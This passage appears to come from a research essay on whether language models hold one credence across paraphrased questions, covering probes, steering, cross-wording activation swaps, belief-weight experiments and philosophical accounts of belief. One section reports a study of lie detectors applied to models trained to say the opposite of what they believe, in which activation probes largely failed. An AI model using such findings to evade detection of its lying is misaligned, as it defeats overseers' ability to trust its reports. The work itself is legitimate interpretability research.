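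The experiments at the line break used differences between averages for steering and separate regressions for probing. The researchers did not test whether the probes' directions could also change the ratings, so the probes may have read a different quantity from the one that steering changed. A probe can also transfer across wordings but fail as a steering direction, even if the model uses the information the probe reads. Researchers should therefore also try steering with the difference between averages before treating such a failure as evidence against a shared credence.

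Sadeghi and Becker's third concept, "unknown", is closer to confidence. They built its direction by comparing questions that a model never answered correctly in six attempts with questions that it answered correctly at least once. The model had abstained in most of the "unknown" cases, so the direction partly represents abstention. The separation was less clear for this concept, and in two of the three models the probe's direction produced about as many abstentions as the difference between averages.

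Steering towards "unknown" raised abstention much more on unstable mistakes than on stable ones. When a model's wrong answer appeared in at most two of five samples, abstention rose by 18 to 44 percentage points, depending on the model. When the same wrong answer appeared in at least four of the five, abstention rose by only 2 to 5 points. Random directions with the same side effect also had more effect on the unstable mistakes in all three models, though much less than the "unknown" direction did.

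Unequal effects of this kind could mislead a study of paraphrases. Steering might make a model abstain under one wording but not another, even if it changed the internal variable equally in both runs, because only one run was close enough to the point where the choice flips. Recording the log-odds of each response as well as the choice would reveal changes too small to alter the choice.

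## Moving activations from one wording to another

Confidence swaps in Gemma 3 27B moved activations between different questions, but every question used the same prompt. Testing for a common mediator requires a donor and a recipient with different wordings. If one internal variable controls confidence under both wordings, copying its value from the donor to the recipient should change the recipient's confidence about as much as copying it from a donor with the recipient's own wording.

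### The cross-wording swap

Suppose wording A is "Is it true that X directed Y?" and wording B is "Was X the director of Y?". The donor is a question the model confidently answers "yes" to, such as the one about Fincher and *Fight Club*, in wording A. The recipient is a question about an obscure film in wording B, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5. Researchers choose a position and layer that might hold the mediator, copy the donor's activation there into the recipient's run, and record the change in the log-odds of "yes". They then repeat the swap with confident donors in wording B and calculate:

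ratio = shift(A → B) / shift(B → B)

A ratio of 1 means a value from wording A works as well as one from wording B, and 0 means it has no effect. Both shifts are measured in wording B because wordings can respond to the same credence with different strengths, as the loadings in the one-factor model allow. If wording B responds weakly, both shifts are small but the ratio stays the same. The ratio also allows for patches that carry over only part of the confidence. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* notes that full recovery would require patching the whole distributed circuit, not one position in one layer.

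As in the swaps within one prompt, each shift should be the difference between a confident donor and a donor whose confidence matches the recipient's. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Activation copied into the recipient | Log-odds of "yes" | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.50 |
| Confident donor, wording B | 1.4 | 0.80 |
| Same-confidence donor, wording B | −0.1 | 0.48 |
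| Confident donor, wording A | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| Same-confidence donor, wording A | −0.2 | 0.45 |
| Confident donor, wording A, next token | 0.1 | 0.52 |
| Random direction, same size of change | 0.0 | 0.50 |

The shift from wording B is 1.4 − (−0.1) = 1.5 and the shift from wording A is 1.0 − (−0.2) = 1.2, so the ratio is 1.2 / 1.5 = 0.8. The patch at the next token has almost no effect, which suggests that the chosen position matters. The random direction has no effect, so the size of the change cannot explain the result. As with probes, the ratio is unreliable when the denominator is close to zero.

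Donors to which the model confidently answers "no" would show which kind of confidence the variable carries. They should push the recipient towards "no" if the variable carries a credence in the proposition, but make the model surer of whichever answer it already favours if the variable carries answer confidence.

A ratio near 1 would show that later layers use the value in the same way under both wordings, but not that the value has the same origin. Two separate records of who directed which film could feed into one variable. Swapping activations between two wordings of the *same* question would help test whether the origin is shared, because the swap should carry over any difference in confidence that already exists at that point in the run.

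### Choosing where to patch

A patch can pass this test trivially if it comes too early or too late in the run. At the start, the activations are just the vectors for the prompt's tokens, so replacing all of them replaces the question. The model then computes its confidence on the donor's question, and the ratio is close to 1 whether or not the wordings share a representation.

*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) describes a patch that could be mistaken for transferring a fact. After training on statements about countries, the small model Pythia-410M could complete the facts as sentences but never produced them in a list format. Copying the activation at the final position from a sentence run into a list run raised the share of exact answers from 0% to about 96% in the best layers. But an activation from a sentence about a *different* fact worked nearly as well, giving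 95.9% at layer 3 compared with 96.2% for the same fact. Apparently, the patch moved the form of the request and the model retrieved the fact from its own prompt. At layer 0, the patch was equivalent to rewriting the prompt's last token.

In a confidence experiment, a donor in wording A might raise confidence only because wording A makes the model more likely to answer "yes". The same-confidence donor controls for this because it is also in wording A.

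An activation near the output may already contain the reply. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) copied activations from a run with step-by-step reasoning into the last prompt position of a run that had to answer immediately. For Llama 3.1 8B, it used layers 27, 29 and 31 of 32. Such copying can show which states in the reasoning lead to a correct answer, but a state that late may carry the answer. Likewise, a late patch from a run that is about to write "yes" can make the recipient run write "yes" without changing any earlier estimate.

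Similarity between activations is a poor guide to whether a patch avoids this problem. In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) studied words such as "bank" in contexts that gave them different meanings. The activations for the two meanings differed most in the middle layers and became more alike in the late layers, but patching showed that the late-layer differences determined the model's predictions.

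The mediator has to carry confidence without carrying the question or the reply. Researchers can check for question content by testing whether the patched model starts answering the donor's question, or whether the effect depends on the donor's topic. They can check for a prepared reply by patching the activation from a yes-or-no question into a run that asks for a number. A copied "yes" would produce a malformed reply, whereas a confidence value should change the number.

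In some tasks, the search can also start too early in the prompt, before any confidence exists. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* found that in Gemma 3 27B's multiple-choice runs, activations at the end of the question, before the options, explained almost none of the variance in either measure of confidence. Information about confidence appeared only after the model had processed the options.

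### Directions that change the output without normally being used

A whole activation contains far more than confidence, so it is tempting to move only one direction. If **v** is a direction of length 1, the patch replaces how far the recipient's activation extends along **v** with how far the donor's does:

patched = recipient + (donor · **v** − recipient · **v**) **v**

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can change the output as intended even if the model does not normally use the direction. Their simplest example is a network that turns an input *x* into three numbers, (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs twice the second number plus the third. The first number has no effect on the output and the second is always 0 in normal use, so the output is just the third number, which equals the input.

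If the recipient has input 1 and the donor has input 5, their activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the recipient's activations to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as the donor's. But the third number hasn't changed. The patch used the difference between the inputs in the first number, which doesn't affect the output, to change the second number, which is normally constant.

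Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model had to finish sentences in which two people, such as Mary and John, go shopping and John then hands something to the other person, whose name is the right ending. The researchers searched for a direction that carried the order of the names in one layer's MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token position separately. Patching along this direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, although patching the MLP's entire activation slightly strengthened that preference. When they kept only the part of the direction that can affect the MLP's output, the effect fell to 13.5%.

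A direction in the residual stream, the running sum of all the layers' outputs, did much better. It removed 140.7% of the preference, so the model favoured the wrong name on average. After the same restriction, it removed 127.5%. Patching the whole residual stream removed 123.6%.

The cross-wording ratio doesn't rule out this illusion. If an unused part of the activation varies with confidence under both wordings, patching along a suitable direction could shift the recipient equally whichever wording the patch comes from, giving a ratio of 1. Researchers should also patch the whole activation and check that the effect doesn't depend on the part of the direction that later weights map to zero.

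Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion" and argue that the check can also reject a direction the model really uses. In the three-number network, they apply it to the direction of the third number, which carries the signal, and the output after patching falls from 5 to 1.8. Removing the ignored part shortens the direction, and the 1.8 depends on not rescaling it to length 1. Without rescaling, the illusory direction gives 2.6, so it would look better than the real one. When both are rescaled, each gives 5. The toy network therefore can't show whether the check works in a language model, where the weights read many directions instead of one.

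Wu and colleagues also note that the direction in GPT-2's MLP flipped the model's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases, which they take as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure changes in log-odds, because several components may each contribute part of a signal. This is also a good reason to use log-odds for confidence, but a direction that has a far larger effect than the whole activation containing it still needs an explanation.

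### The closest experiments on confidence

No published experiment appears to have moved confidence from one wording to another and compared the resulting shift with the shift from a donor in the recipient's own wording. Miao and Ungar, for example, built their steering direction and tested it under the same prompt.

*DualStake* (2026) linked two confidence reports in research agents that retrieve documents and state how strong the evidence is before stating their confidence in an answer. Patching in the average activation from correctly answered cases generally shifted the expected answer confidence more than patching in the activation from one random case. The effect was clearest in the middle layers of the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B and weaker in the base model. An average is less noisy than a single activation, so an average over random cases would have been a fairer control. The study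 also does not test paraphrases, because the strength of the evidence and confidence in an answer are different things.

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that make small models state high confidence in wrong answers. They measured confidence as the average raw score for numbers from 70 to 99 minus the average for numbers from 0 to 30. For Qwen2.5-3B, they repeated the search with three rewordings of the request for confidence, including "How certain are you that it is correct?" For each rewording, six to eight of the ten highest-ranked components were the same as under the original request.

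This overlap is weaker evidence than it looks. Eight of the original ten components were MLPs in the last twelve layers, and two random sets of eight from those twelve would share about five on average. In addition, the search identified components at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to write a number, so we would expect components that simply produce high numbers to recur. Zhao and colleagues repeated the search for each request but did not move activations between requests.

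Their controls also raise doubts about what the components represent. The confidence measure fell by 8.50 when they replaced a model's wrong answer with the correct one, by 7.71 when they used another plausible wrong answer, and by 8.68 when they used something irrelevant, such as "board game" as a person's occupation. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the components respond to the answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether it is correct. A swap experiment should therefore use only answers the model gave, or it may transfer the difference between the model's own answer and someone else's.

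In another group of cases, substituting the truth raised confidence, and none of the ten highest-ranked components were among the original ten. This result does not support a general confidence variable, which should be involved in both increases and decreases, although Zhao and colleagues expected an opposite effect to involve different components.

### Task components shared between prompt styles

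The cross-wording design has worked better for tasks than for confidence. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared instructions such as "The capital city of Japan is" with prompts that give examples, such as "Korea: Seoul; Japan:". The study looked at attention heads, the components that move information between token positions. When translated into vocabulary, the outputs of some heads described the task, with words like "cities" for the capital task and "opposite" for antonyms.

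Across 17 tasks in Llama-3.1-8B, the two prompt styles shared an average of 73% of these heads. The definition was broad, since a head qualified if one of its top ten words described the task in at least 10% of prompts. Two prompts can also use a shared head differently. For example, one head produced "cities" for capitals and "companies" for the makers of products.

Patching gave better evidence. Yang and colleagues averaged the heads' activations over prompts of one type, which removed information about particular answers, and inserted a scaled version of the average into bare prompts such as "Japan:". Activations from five wordings of the instruction and from example prompts improved accuracy by similar amounts. Activations from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not. Like the ratio, this test compares patches from different sources into one recipient, but here the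 recipient contains neither wording.

How strongly the shared heads responded also helped explain why some prompts failed. Prompts that led to correct answers activated more of these heads, and did so more strongly, than prompts that led to mistakes. Inserting a stronger version of the average activation repaired some of the failures. Confidence could work similarly. The same components would mediate it under every wording, but the model would make a new, wording-dependent estimate for each prompt instead of retrieving one stored credence.

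However, credence is a quantity rather than a category like a task, so a model can treat two prompts as requests for capitals and still be more confident in one answer than the other. Yang and colleagues also cite earlier work that found mostly different heads for another kind of task representation, so the same prompts may share some components but not others.

### Authority cues and borrowed directions

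Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, studied something closer to a degree of belief. Their prompts presented a false claim with high authority ("The grass is definitely purple") or low authority ("There is an unverified rumor that the grass is purple"). The models followed the false claim more often when its authority was high. The researchers used prompts with true claims to find a direction for authority, then swapped the activations' values along that direction between prompts with false claims.

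Swapping values at eight layers shifted behaviour by 68% of the gap for Qwen2.5-7B, 56% for Llama-3.1-8B and 30% for OLMo-2-7B. These percentages add the effects of swaps in both directions, so complete swaps would score 200%. In Qwen, the average swap therefore moved the choice by about a third of the gap.

Directions from four types of cue (wording, the source's credibility, cited evidence and consensus) also worked on one another's prompts. A direction based on the difference between "I might be wrong" and "I am certain" had little effect. But that change of phrase altered Qwen's behaviour by only about 0.01, which left the direction almost nothing to capture, so the result is only weak evidence about whether confidence transfers. The phrases also express the confidence of whoever makes the claim, not the model's confidence in its own answer.

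Shih and colleagues then tested transfer from questions about colours to questions about what objects are made of, and the reverse. Dividing the effect of a borrowed direction by that of a direction from the task itself gives a close analogue of the cross-wording ratio:

| Task tested | Gap closed, borrowed direction | Gap closed, task's own direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | 8.5% | 57.4% | 0.15 |
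| Colours | 21.4% | 73.6% | 0.29 |

In these tests, the values came from the task being tested and only the direction came from another task. For materials, the researchers also did the reverse, inserting values from the colour task along the material task's own direction. This closed 68.4% of the gap, compared with 7.7% when they broke the link between the values and high or low authority. A failed transfer can therefore mean that two tasks use different directions, even if a value from one task can work in the other.

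In the successful transfer, however, patching in average activations instead of those from individual prompts still closed 70% to 77% of the gap, so the patch may have conveyed only whether authority was high or low. A test of credence should use donor prompts at several confidence levels, such as 0.6, 0.8 and 0.95, and check that the recipient's confidence rises in the same order.

Authority could also be read almost perfectly across questions about US states and countries, with an AUROC of at least 0.995, but the borrowed directions changed the choice by at most 0.038, compared with natural gaps of 0.454 and 0.492. These interventions changed one layer at a time, whereas the colour and material swaps changed eight, which may partly explain the small effect.

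### Coin tosses and the weight of a belief

All these tests measure an effect on the current answer, but two beliefs can give the same answer and still differ. Suppose one person sees one head in two tosses of an unfamiliar coin, and another sees 20 heads in 40. If both started out considering every possible rate of heads equally likely, both should now give the next toss a 0.5 chance of heads. After one more head, the first person should move to 0.60 and the second only to 0.51, because the second has seen more tosses.

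In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a belief's content as its current prediction and its weight as the number of new observations it is worth. They gave language models the results of 64 coin tosses, either as a full record or as a summary of the counts, which both contain the same evidence about the coin. They then selected cases in which the two formats led to estimates within 0.02 of each other, and added the same 16 new tosses to both.

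The table gives the difference between the estimate after new tosses with 75% heads and the estimate after new tosses with 25% heads:

| Model | After a record | After a summary |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.11 | 0.04 |

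Only Qwen3-32B responded equally in both cases, and it did so only when asked for the probability of heads on the next toss. When asked for the expected number of heads in 100 tosses, it gave the summary about five times the weight of the record.

To calculate weight, Li and colleagues fit a line that predicts the final estimate from the share of heads in the old evidence, with slope *a*, and in the new evidence, with slope *S*. With *m* new tosses, the weight is:

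*w* = *m* × *a* / *S*

For an ideal observer with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, *a* is 64/82 and *S* is 16/82, so *w* is 64. Across nine models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, *w* ranged from 20 to 53 when the old tosses were given as a record and from 9 to 151 when they were given as a summary. When three of the models reasoned first and wrote out the counts, *w* was between 58 and 67 for both forms.

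The two ways of asking for an estimate are particularly relevant to paraphrases because they have the same ideal answer. When a source simply reported the coin's probability of heads, Qwen3-8B gave the report a weight of 288 tosses under the expected-number question and 10 under the next-toss question. Llama-3.1-8B did not revise its estimate under the expected-number question, but gave the report a weight of 54 tosses under the next-toss question. A model can therefore give matching answers to two wordings while responding very differently to evidence under each.

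### Installing an answer without its weight

Li and colleagues also changed models' beliefs by steering their activations once, at the end of a record of 16 tosses, along the difference between activations for records with 75% and 25% heads. In the two 8-billion-parameter models, this changed the prediction for the next toss about as much as real differences between records did, and in one case more. After 16 new tosses, at most 12% of the steered change remained in Llama-3.1-8B and at most 24% in Qwen3-8B, compared with 42% and 43% of the change from real differences. A neutral passage of the same length did not remove the steered change, so the new evidence caused the loss.

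Qwen3.8-27B behaved differently and kept 34% to 61% of the steered change, compared with 29% for real records. Most of its layers carry information forward in a running state instead of attending to earlier tokens. That may explain the difference, but Li and colleagues tested only one such model, so they cannot separate the effect of this design from the effects of the model's other features.

Li and colleagues also transplanted activations from the last one or four positions of a 64-toss record into an 8-toss record. In Qwen3.8-27B, the transplant moved the prediction by at most 14% of the difference between donor and recipient and transferred none of the weight. The recipient's belief had a weight of about 2 tosses with or without the transplant, compared with 21 for the long record. They suggest that the models don't store the amount of evidence behind a belief and recover its weight by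 attending to the text again. In Llama-3.1-8B, hiding the first 48 of 64 tosses from later positions reduced content to 34% of its original value and weight to 29%, which fits this explanation.

A question about who directed *Fight Club* may work differently, because the evidence came from training rather than the prompt. Still, the coin experiments show that a patch can change an answer without giving the model the belief that would normally produce it. A variable that represents the same credence under two wordings should therefore produce the same updates as well as the same answer.

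For a yes-or-no proposition, Bayes' rule gives a simple prediction:

new log-odds = old log-odds + ln [P(evidence if true) / P(evidence if false)]

If both wordings start from the same credence and the model judges the evidence the same way under both, the evidence should change the credence equally. To test this, researchers could insert the evidence after the patched position but before the request for an answer. Suppose they patch the obscure-film question from wording A and from wording B, adjust the strengths so that both patches give log-odds of 1.4, and then add a passage that names another director. If the log-odds fall to 0.9 with the patch from wording B but to −0.5 with the patch from wording A, the patches did not produce the same belief, even though they gave the same answer before the passage was added.

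Two patches would pass this comparison if their effects faded equally, even if neither produced a lasting belief. Researchers would therefore also need to test unpatched questions in wording B about similarly obscure films, with initial log-odds near 1.4. By replacing the evidence with a neutral passage of the same length, they could measure how much of any fall in log-odds comes from the extra text rather than the evidence.

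## What failed tests would and would not show

Suppose a language model failed all these tests: probes fitted on one wording failed on the others, and swapping activations between wordings left its confidence unchanged. The model might have no shared credence, or the tests might have missed it. The failures are stronger evidence that it has none the more often the tests would succeed on a model that does have one.

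How much a failed test lowers the chance that a model has a shared credence depends on how often the test finds one that exists. As an invented example, suppose the chance starts at 50% and the test wrongly finds a shared credence in 5% of models that lack one. If the test finds a shared credence in 90% of the models that have one, a failure lowers the chance to about 10%. If it finds one in only 30% of them, a failure lowers the chance to about 42%.

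### Trying the method on a known belief

Researchers can estimate how often a method succeeds by testing it on models whose beliefs they already know. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) did this for lie detectors, using 13 models trained to believe the opposite of what they said. The hidden beliefs appeared in the models' written reasoning and carried over to new tasks. The detectors were a judge that read the reasoning, a classifier based on token probabilities, and two activation probes.

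When a prompt led ordinary models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. On the 13 trained models, the classifier and both probes did much worse, even though the models held the beliefs being tested for. Only the judge still performed well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (guessing gives 0.5), partly because the models were selected for having beliefs that were readable in their reasoning. Beliefs installed by special training may also be represented unusually, so these failures don't give an error rate for ordinary facts about films.

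A similar check for paraphrases could start with a prompt stating that, according to a reliable record, there is a 70% chance that a certain person directed an invented film. If the model then answers about 0.7 under every wording of the question, its answers share that sentence as a source, and a method that finds nothing in common between them has failed the check. A method that passes might still miss a belief stored in the weights.

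### Ways to miss a shared credence

A test can fail because it compares the wrong layers. Herrmann and Levinstein cite Marks and Tegmark's finding that truth probes work best at later layers when sentences combine more claims, and suggest that a model may have to evaluate "A" and "B" separately before it can evaluate "A and B". A roundabout wording might likewise need more layers to process than a direct one. If the same value appears at layer 14 for one wording and at layer 18 for the other, a comparison at layer 14 will find no match. Researchers can avoid this by finding the best layer for each wording on a separate set of questions, then copying activations from layer 14 of one run to layer 18 of the other.

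The model may also represent confidence nonlinearly. Suppose two numbers in the activation vector have the same sign when confidence is high, (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and opposite signs when it is low, (1, −1) or (−1, 1). If all four cases are equally common, every linear probe has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. The average activation is (0, 0) for both high and low confidence, so subtracting one average from the other gives no steering direction either. But the product of the two numbers separates high from low confidence perfectly. Swapping the whole activation would also work because it copies both numbers, so a failed swap is more informative here than a failed probe.

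Swaps can miss a shared representation if the model spreads its confidence over many positions. If later layers average a signal over ten positions, replacing the activation at one of them moves the output only a tenth as far as replacing all ten would. Extra copies of the signal can hide the effect entirely, as they did when Gemma judged its own answers.

A probe can also fail a test because its training labels record what is true rather than what the model believes. If a model has false beliefs about 200 of 1,000 statements, a probe that read its beliefs perfectly would match the labels only 80% of the time. Researchers who expected 95% would wrongly blame the model or the probe. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore recommend starting with claims the model should have true beliefs about, and looking for systematic false beliefs only once a method works.

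Failed tests that share a weakness should not count as separate pieces of evidence. If the model encodes confidence nonlinearly, for example, ten linear probes will all fail for the same reason.

### Paraphrases that carry evidence

Two sentences that look equivalent may express different propositions. Joel and Ethan Coen directed *No Country for Old Men* together, so "Did Joel Coen direct it?" has a clear answer, but a model could reasonably give a less confident answer to "Was Joel Coen the director?"

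Even when two questions ask about the same proposition, their wording can be evidence about the answer. Economists have raised this point about the framing effects that Tversky and Kahneman found, in which people choose differently when the same options are described in different words. The participants may have drawn conclusions from what the experimenters mentioned or left out. If so, they were responding to extra information, and changing their choices was not inconsistent.

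A language model could do the same. Suppose its credence that Fincher directed *Fight Club* is 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, and that in its training text people ask "Is it really true that...?" three times as often about false claims as about true ones. When the question is worded that way, Bayes' rule reduces the odds to 3 to 1 and the credence to 0.75. Both credences are consistent with a single set of beliefs, but anyone who expects the same answer under every wording will count the difference as a failure.

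If the wording lowers the log-odds by the same amount for every film (here ln 3, or 1.10), the one-factor model absorbs the effect into the wording's constant. The problem is harder to spot inside the language model, because the internal value differs between wordings and a swap carries the difference over, just as it would if the language model made a fresh estimate for each prompt. Researchers could measure the same shift on invented films, which the language model has no stored beliefs about. They could also tell the language model that a computer picked the wording at random. If the difference between wordings then disappears, the wording was probably serving as evidence.

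### Several stores of belief

Once researchers have ruled out these problems, a failed test can support one of several accounts of the model. The first is fragmentation, the view that a mind's information is divided into parts and that the mind uses different parts in different situations.

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, give the example of Jack, whose neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. When someone asks Jack how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he replies at once that she is the person in 23-H, but when asked who lives in 23-H, he can't remember. Whether we say that he believes she lives there or that he doesn't, we mispredict one of his answers. Elga and Rayo instead use an access table, in which each row gives a kind of situation and the information available to him in it.

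The rows can also contain degrees of belief. *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* represents one state of mind as a family of credence functions, each for a different choice situation. A model that gives 0.92 under one wording and 0.61 under another would then have two credences in the same proposition.

An access table can fit any set of answers if every wording gets its own row. Elga and Rayo recognise that such a table would merely list dispositions, so they want rows broad enough to give a systematic description. For paraphrases, this means finding a few groups of wordings. Suppose 20 wordings fall into three groups, and swaps work within each group but not between groups. Fragmentation has predicted something if a new wording also fits one of the three groups, but it has explained nothing if every new wording needs its own group.

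Elga and Rayo make no claim about how a mind stores its information. They borrow Parikh's analogy of a customer who wants a book quickly and doesn't care whether it comes from a warehouse or is printed on demand. By contrast, Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021), in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, argue that people store beliefs in separate data structures, that several of these may hold copies of the same belief, and that learning something new usually changes only one structure at a time.

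In one of Bendaña and Mandelbaum's examples, a dog learns in one room that a bell means food and unlearns it in a second room, but salivates at the bell again when it returns to the first. An equivalent test would be to fine-tune a language model to correct a false belief under wording B. If the model still gives the old answer under wording A, that is some evidence of separate copies of the belief, though the fine-tuning may only have changed how the model answers wording B. Bendaña and Mandelbaum also predict that the beliefs with the most copies will be the hardest to revise.

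Several stores can look like one store with poor access. Bendaña and Mandelbaum see no important difference between two databases that a mind can use only one at a time and one database that is only half accessible. They also say they have no idea how to tell whether information is badly organised or the search for it is bad. Activation patching can sometimes distinguish the two. For example, a patch from a different fact made Pythia-410M complete its lists correctly. The patch could not have supplied the missing facts, so the model already had them but had failed to retrieve them.

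*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes fragmentation from another explanation of limited access, based on how thinkers process their representations. If processing is the obstacle, giving the model more time to reason should bring its answers to different wordings of a question closer together. If the information is fragmented into separate stores, the answers might still disagree.

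### A range instead of a number

A model might also have the same credence under every wording, but that credence might not be a single number. Elga and Rayo prefer to represent a state of mind by a set of probability functions, which allows an imprecise credence. Suppose some functions in the set give the Fincher claim a probability of 0.60, others give it 0.95, and the rest fall in between. The model then has no best estimate. When a prompt asks for one number, the wording may affect which number in the range the model gives, so 0.92, 0.78 and 0.61 could all express the same state. Averaging them would not give a better estimate of the credence, because the credence has no central value.

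This account needs an independent measure of the range, since any set of answers lies within some range. Bets can provide one. On a common view, someone with this imprecise credence would pay up to 60 points for a bet that wins 100 points if the claim is true, but would sell the same bet only for 95 points or more. Someone with a precise credence of 0.78 would buy or sell at 78. Researchers could measure both prices under one wording, then check that the prices stay the same under the other wordings and that all the stated probabilities fall between them. Caution about bets would also separate the prices, so researchers could also check that the gap is smaller for claims the model has good reason to be precise about, such as the toss of a fair coin.

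Evidence should also move both ends of the range. If a new fact is four times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, Bayes' rule moves the lower end from 0.60 to 0.86 and the upper end from 0.95 to 0.99.

Describing a range takes two numbers. When Smolin and Wilder gave each case a second hidden number, their predictions of the model's answers did not improve. The second number should have helped if the width of the range had varied from case to case, and if bets had followed one end while stated probabilities followed the middle. This result counts somewhat against imprecise credences in their three domains, but they did not test the idea directly, and their method would not have detected a range of constant width.

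### Estimates for one prompt, conversation or persona

If the model builds a new estimate for each prompt, its internal values will differ between wordings but may still be on a common scale. Swaps would then work between any two wordings, whereas with separate stores they should work only between wordings in the same group. The disagreement should also shrink when the prompt supplies the facts that the model would otherwise recall under each wording, such as the titles of Fincher's other films. With separate stores, the answers could still disagree, although a prompt that settled the question would make any model's answers agree.

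A credence might also be stable for longer than one prompt without belonging to the model as a whole. Smolin and Wilder describe three things a belief might belong to: the base model, one instance of it with a particular text in its context window, or the model while it takes on a persona. Their branching experiment, in which answers depended partly on earlier reasoning, gives some support to the second option. To test that option with paraphrases, researchers could copy an unfinished conversation several times and end each copy with a different wording. If the copies agree with each other but not with other conversations about the same film, that would suggest each conversation has its own credence. But the agreement could also come from the text the copies share, so researchers would need to examine activations as well as answers.

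A paraphrase test can also fail because different wordings lead the model to adopt different personas. A question written like an exam might lead it to answer as a cautious examiner, and a chatty version might lead it to answer as a film fan. Researchers could assign one role in the instructions and see whether the answers then agree across wordings. They could also assign two roles and read the activations. If the answers differ while the internal value stays the same, the model has one credence but expresses it differently in each role. If the internal value changes with the role, the credence depends on the persona.

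### No credence

Failed searches alone are weak evidence that the model has no credence. A successful rival explanation would be stronger evidence. For example, a measure of how familiar the phrasing is might predict the model's confidence under every wording. If putting a true claim into rare words also lowered confidence as much as replacing the director's name with a wrong one, while negation and new evidence made no difference, there would be nothing left for a credence to explain. Keeling and Street point out that all statements about how confident the model is in a proposition would then be false, because they presuppose a state that does not exist.

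The table summarises the patterns, on the assumption that the method has already succeeded on a known value.

| Pattern of results | Reading it favours | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Wordings form a few stable groups, and swaps work only within a group | Several stores | One store with poor access, or values at different layers |
| Buying and selling prices stay apart by the same amount under every wording | Imprecise credence | Caution about bets |
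| Internal values differ between wordings, and swaps work between all of them | Fresh estimate for each prompt | Wording that carries evidence |
| Wordings agree within a conversation or role but not across them | Credence of a conversation or persona | Copying from shared text, or role-play on top of one credence |
| Confidence follows familiarity and ignores negation and evidence | No credence | A credence that this kind of answer does not use |

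If the method also fails on the known value, its failure on ordinary facts favours none of these readings.

### Whether belief requires an internal state

How much a failed test of the model's internals matters also depends on what a belief is. Representationalists hold that having a belief requires an internal representation with the right role. In *Does ChatGPT have a mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) examine both internal representations and dispositions to act, and argue that language models satisfy key conditions from several philosophical theories of representation.

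For a representationalist, repeated failures by methods that can find a known value would be good evidence against a single credence. The conflicting results on probe transfer don't yet provide that evidence, because the studies used different labels and changed different parts of the prompt. Repeated failures also wouldn't rule out every kind of belief. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a model might track the truth in a piecemeal way. It would then have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of belief that could meet their four conditions.

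Interpretationists set a different standard. In a definition that Smolin and Wilder quote, Goldstein and Lederman hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, quoted in *AI Wellbeing* (2025), calls any system that is predictable in this way "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". On this view, a capable model could have a credence in the kidney cases even if every probe and swap failed, because one number per patient predicts its answers.

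Unless we limit how answers can be predicted from a hidden number, one number could predict any set of answers. For example, 0.927861 contains all three answers to the Fincher question if we read its digits in pairs as 0.92, 0.78 and 0.61. Smolin and Wilder rule this out by requiring every answer to rise steadily with the hidden number. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, likewise require an interpretation to do more than match past behaviour. It must also be simpler than the alternatives and remain accurate across many circumstances that could have occurred but did not.

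The main reply comes from Keeling and Street's argument that a summary of a model's behaviour has no causal role and so gives no insight into how the model works. If 0.78 only summarises the answers 0.92, 0.78 and 0.61, it cannot have caused the model to give them.

Elga and Rayo suggest that an interpretationist might answer that a theory can explain facts by showing that they fit a pattern. On this view, access tables explain behaviour without describing the mechanism that produces it. They compare this with decision theory, which does not describe how a person's brain produces degrees of belief. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* also gives priority to behaviour, and argues against identifying beliefs by finding internal states that fit a common-sense definition.

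Much of this dispute is about the word "explain", but part of it is about what each side can predict. Suppose a developer corrects a mistake by changing the activations or weights behind one wording. Knowing that the answers to all the wordings have a common cause would show whether the correction will carry over to the others, but a pattern in past answers doesn't. An interpretationist could say that an interpretation also has to cover how the model answers after such changes, but then results from inside the model would matter to interpretationists too.

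### What passing every test would establish

Every test could succeed even if the model has no credence in the proposition. A general estimate of whether its answer is correct, shared across wordings, could also make probes transfer and make a swap change confidence equally under every wording.

Swaps from runs in which the model confidently answers "no" can help distinguish a credence in the proposition from confidence in the answer. But even if these swaps push other answers towards "no", as a credence should, the model might still choose "yes" or "no" in one place and estimate in another how likely that choice is to be right. If it says "yes" with an answer confidence of 0.9, an observer can work out a credence of 0.9, and if it says "no" with the same confidence, a credence of 0.1. All the model's answers would then fit a credence in the proposition, although no variable inside the model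 represented one.

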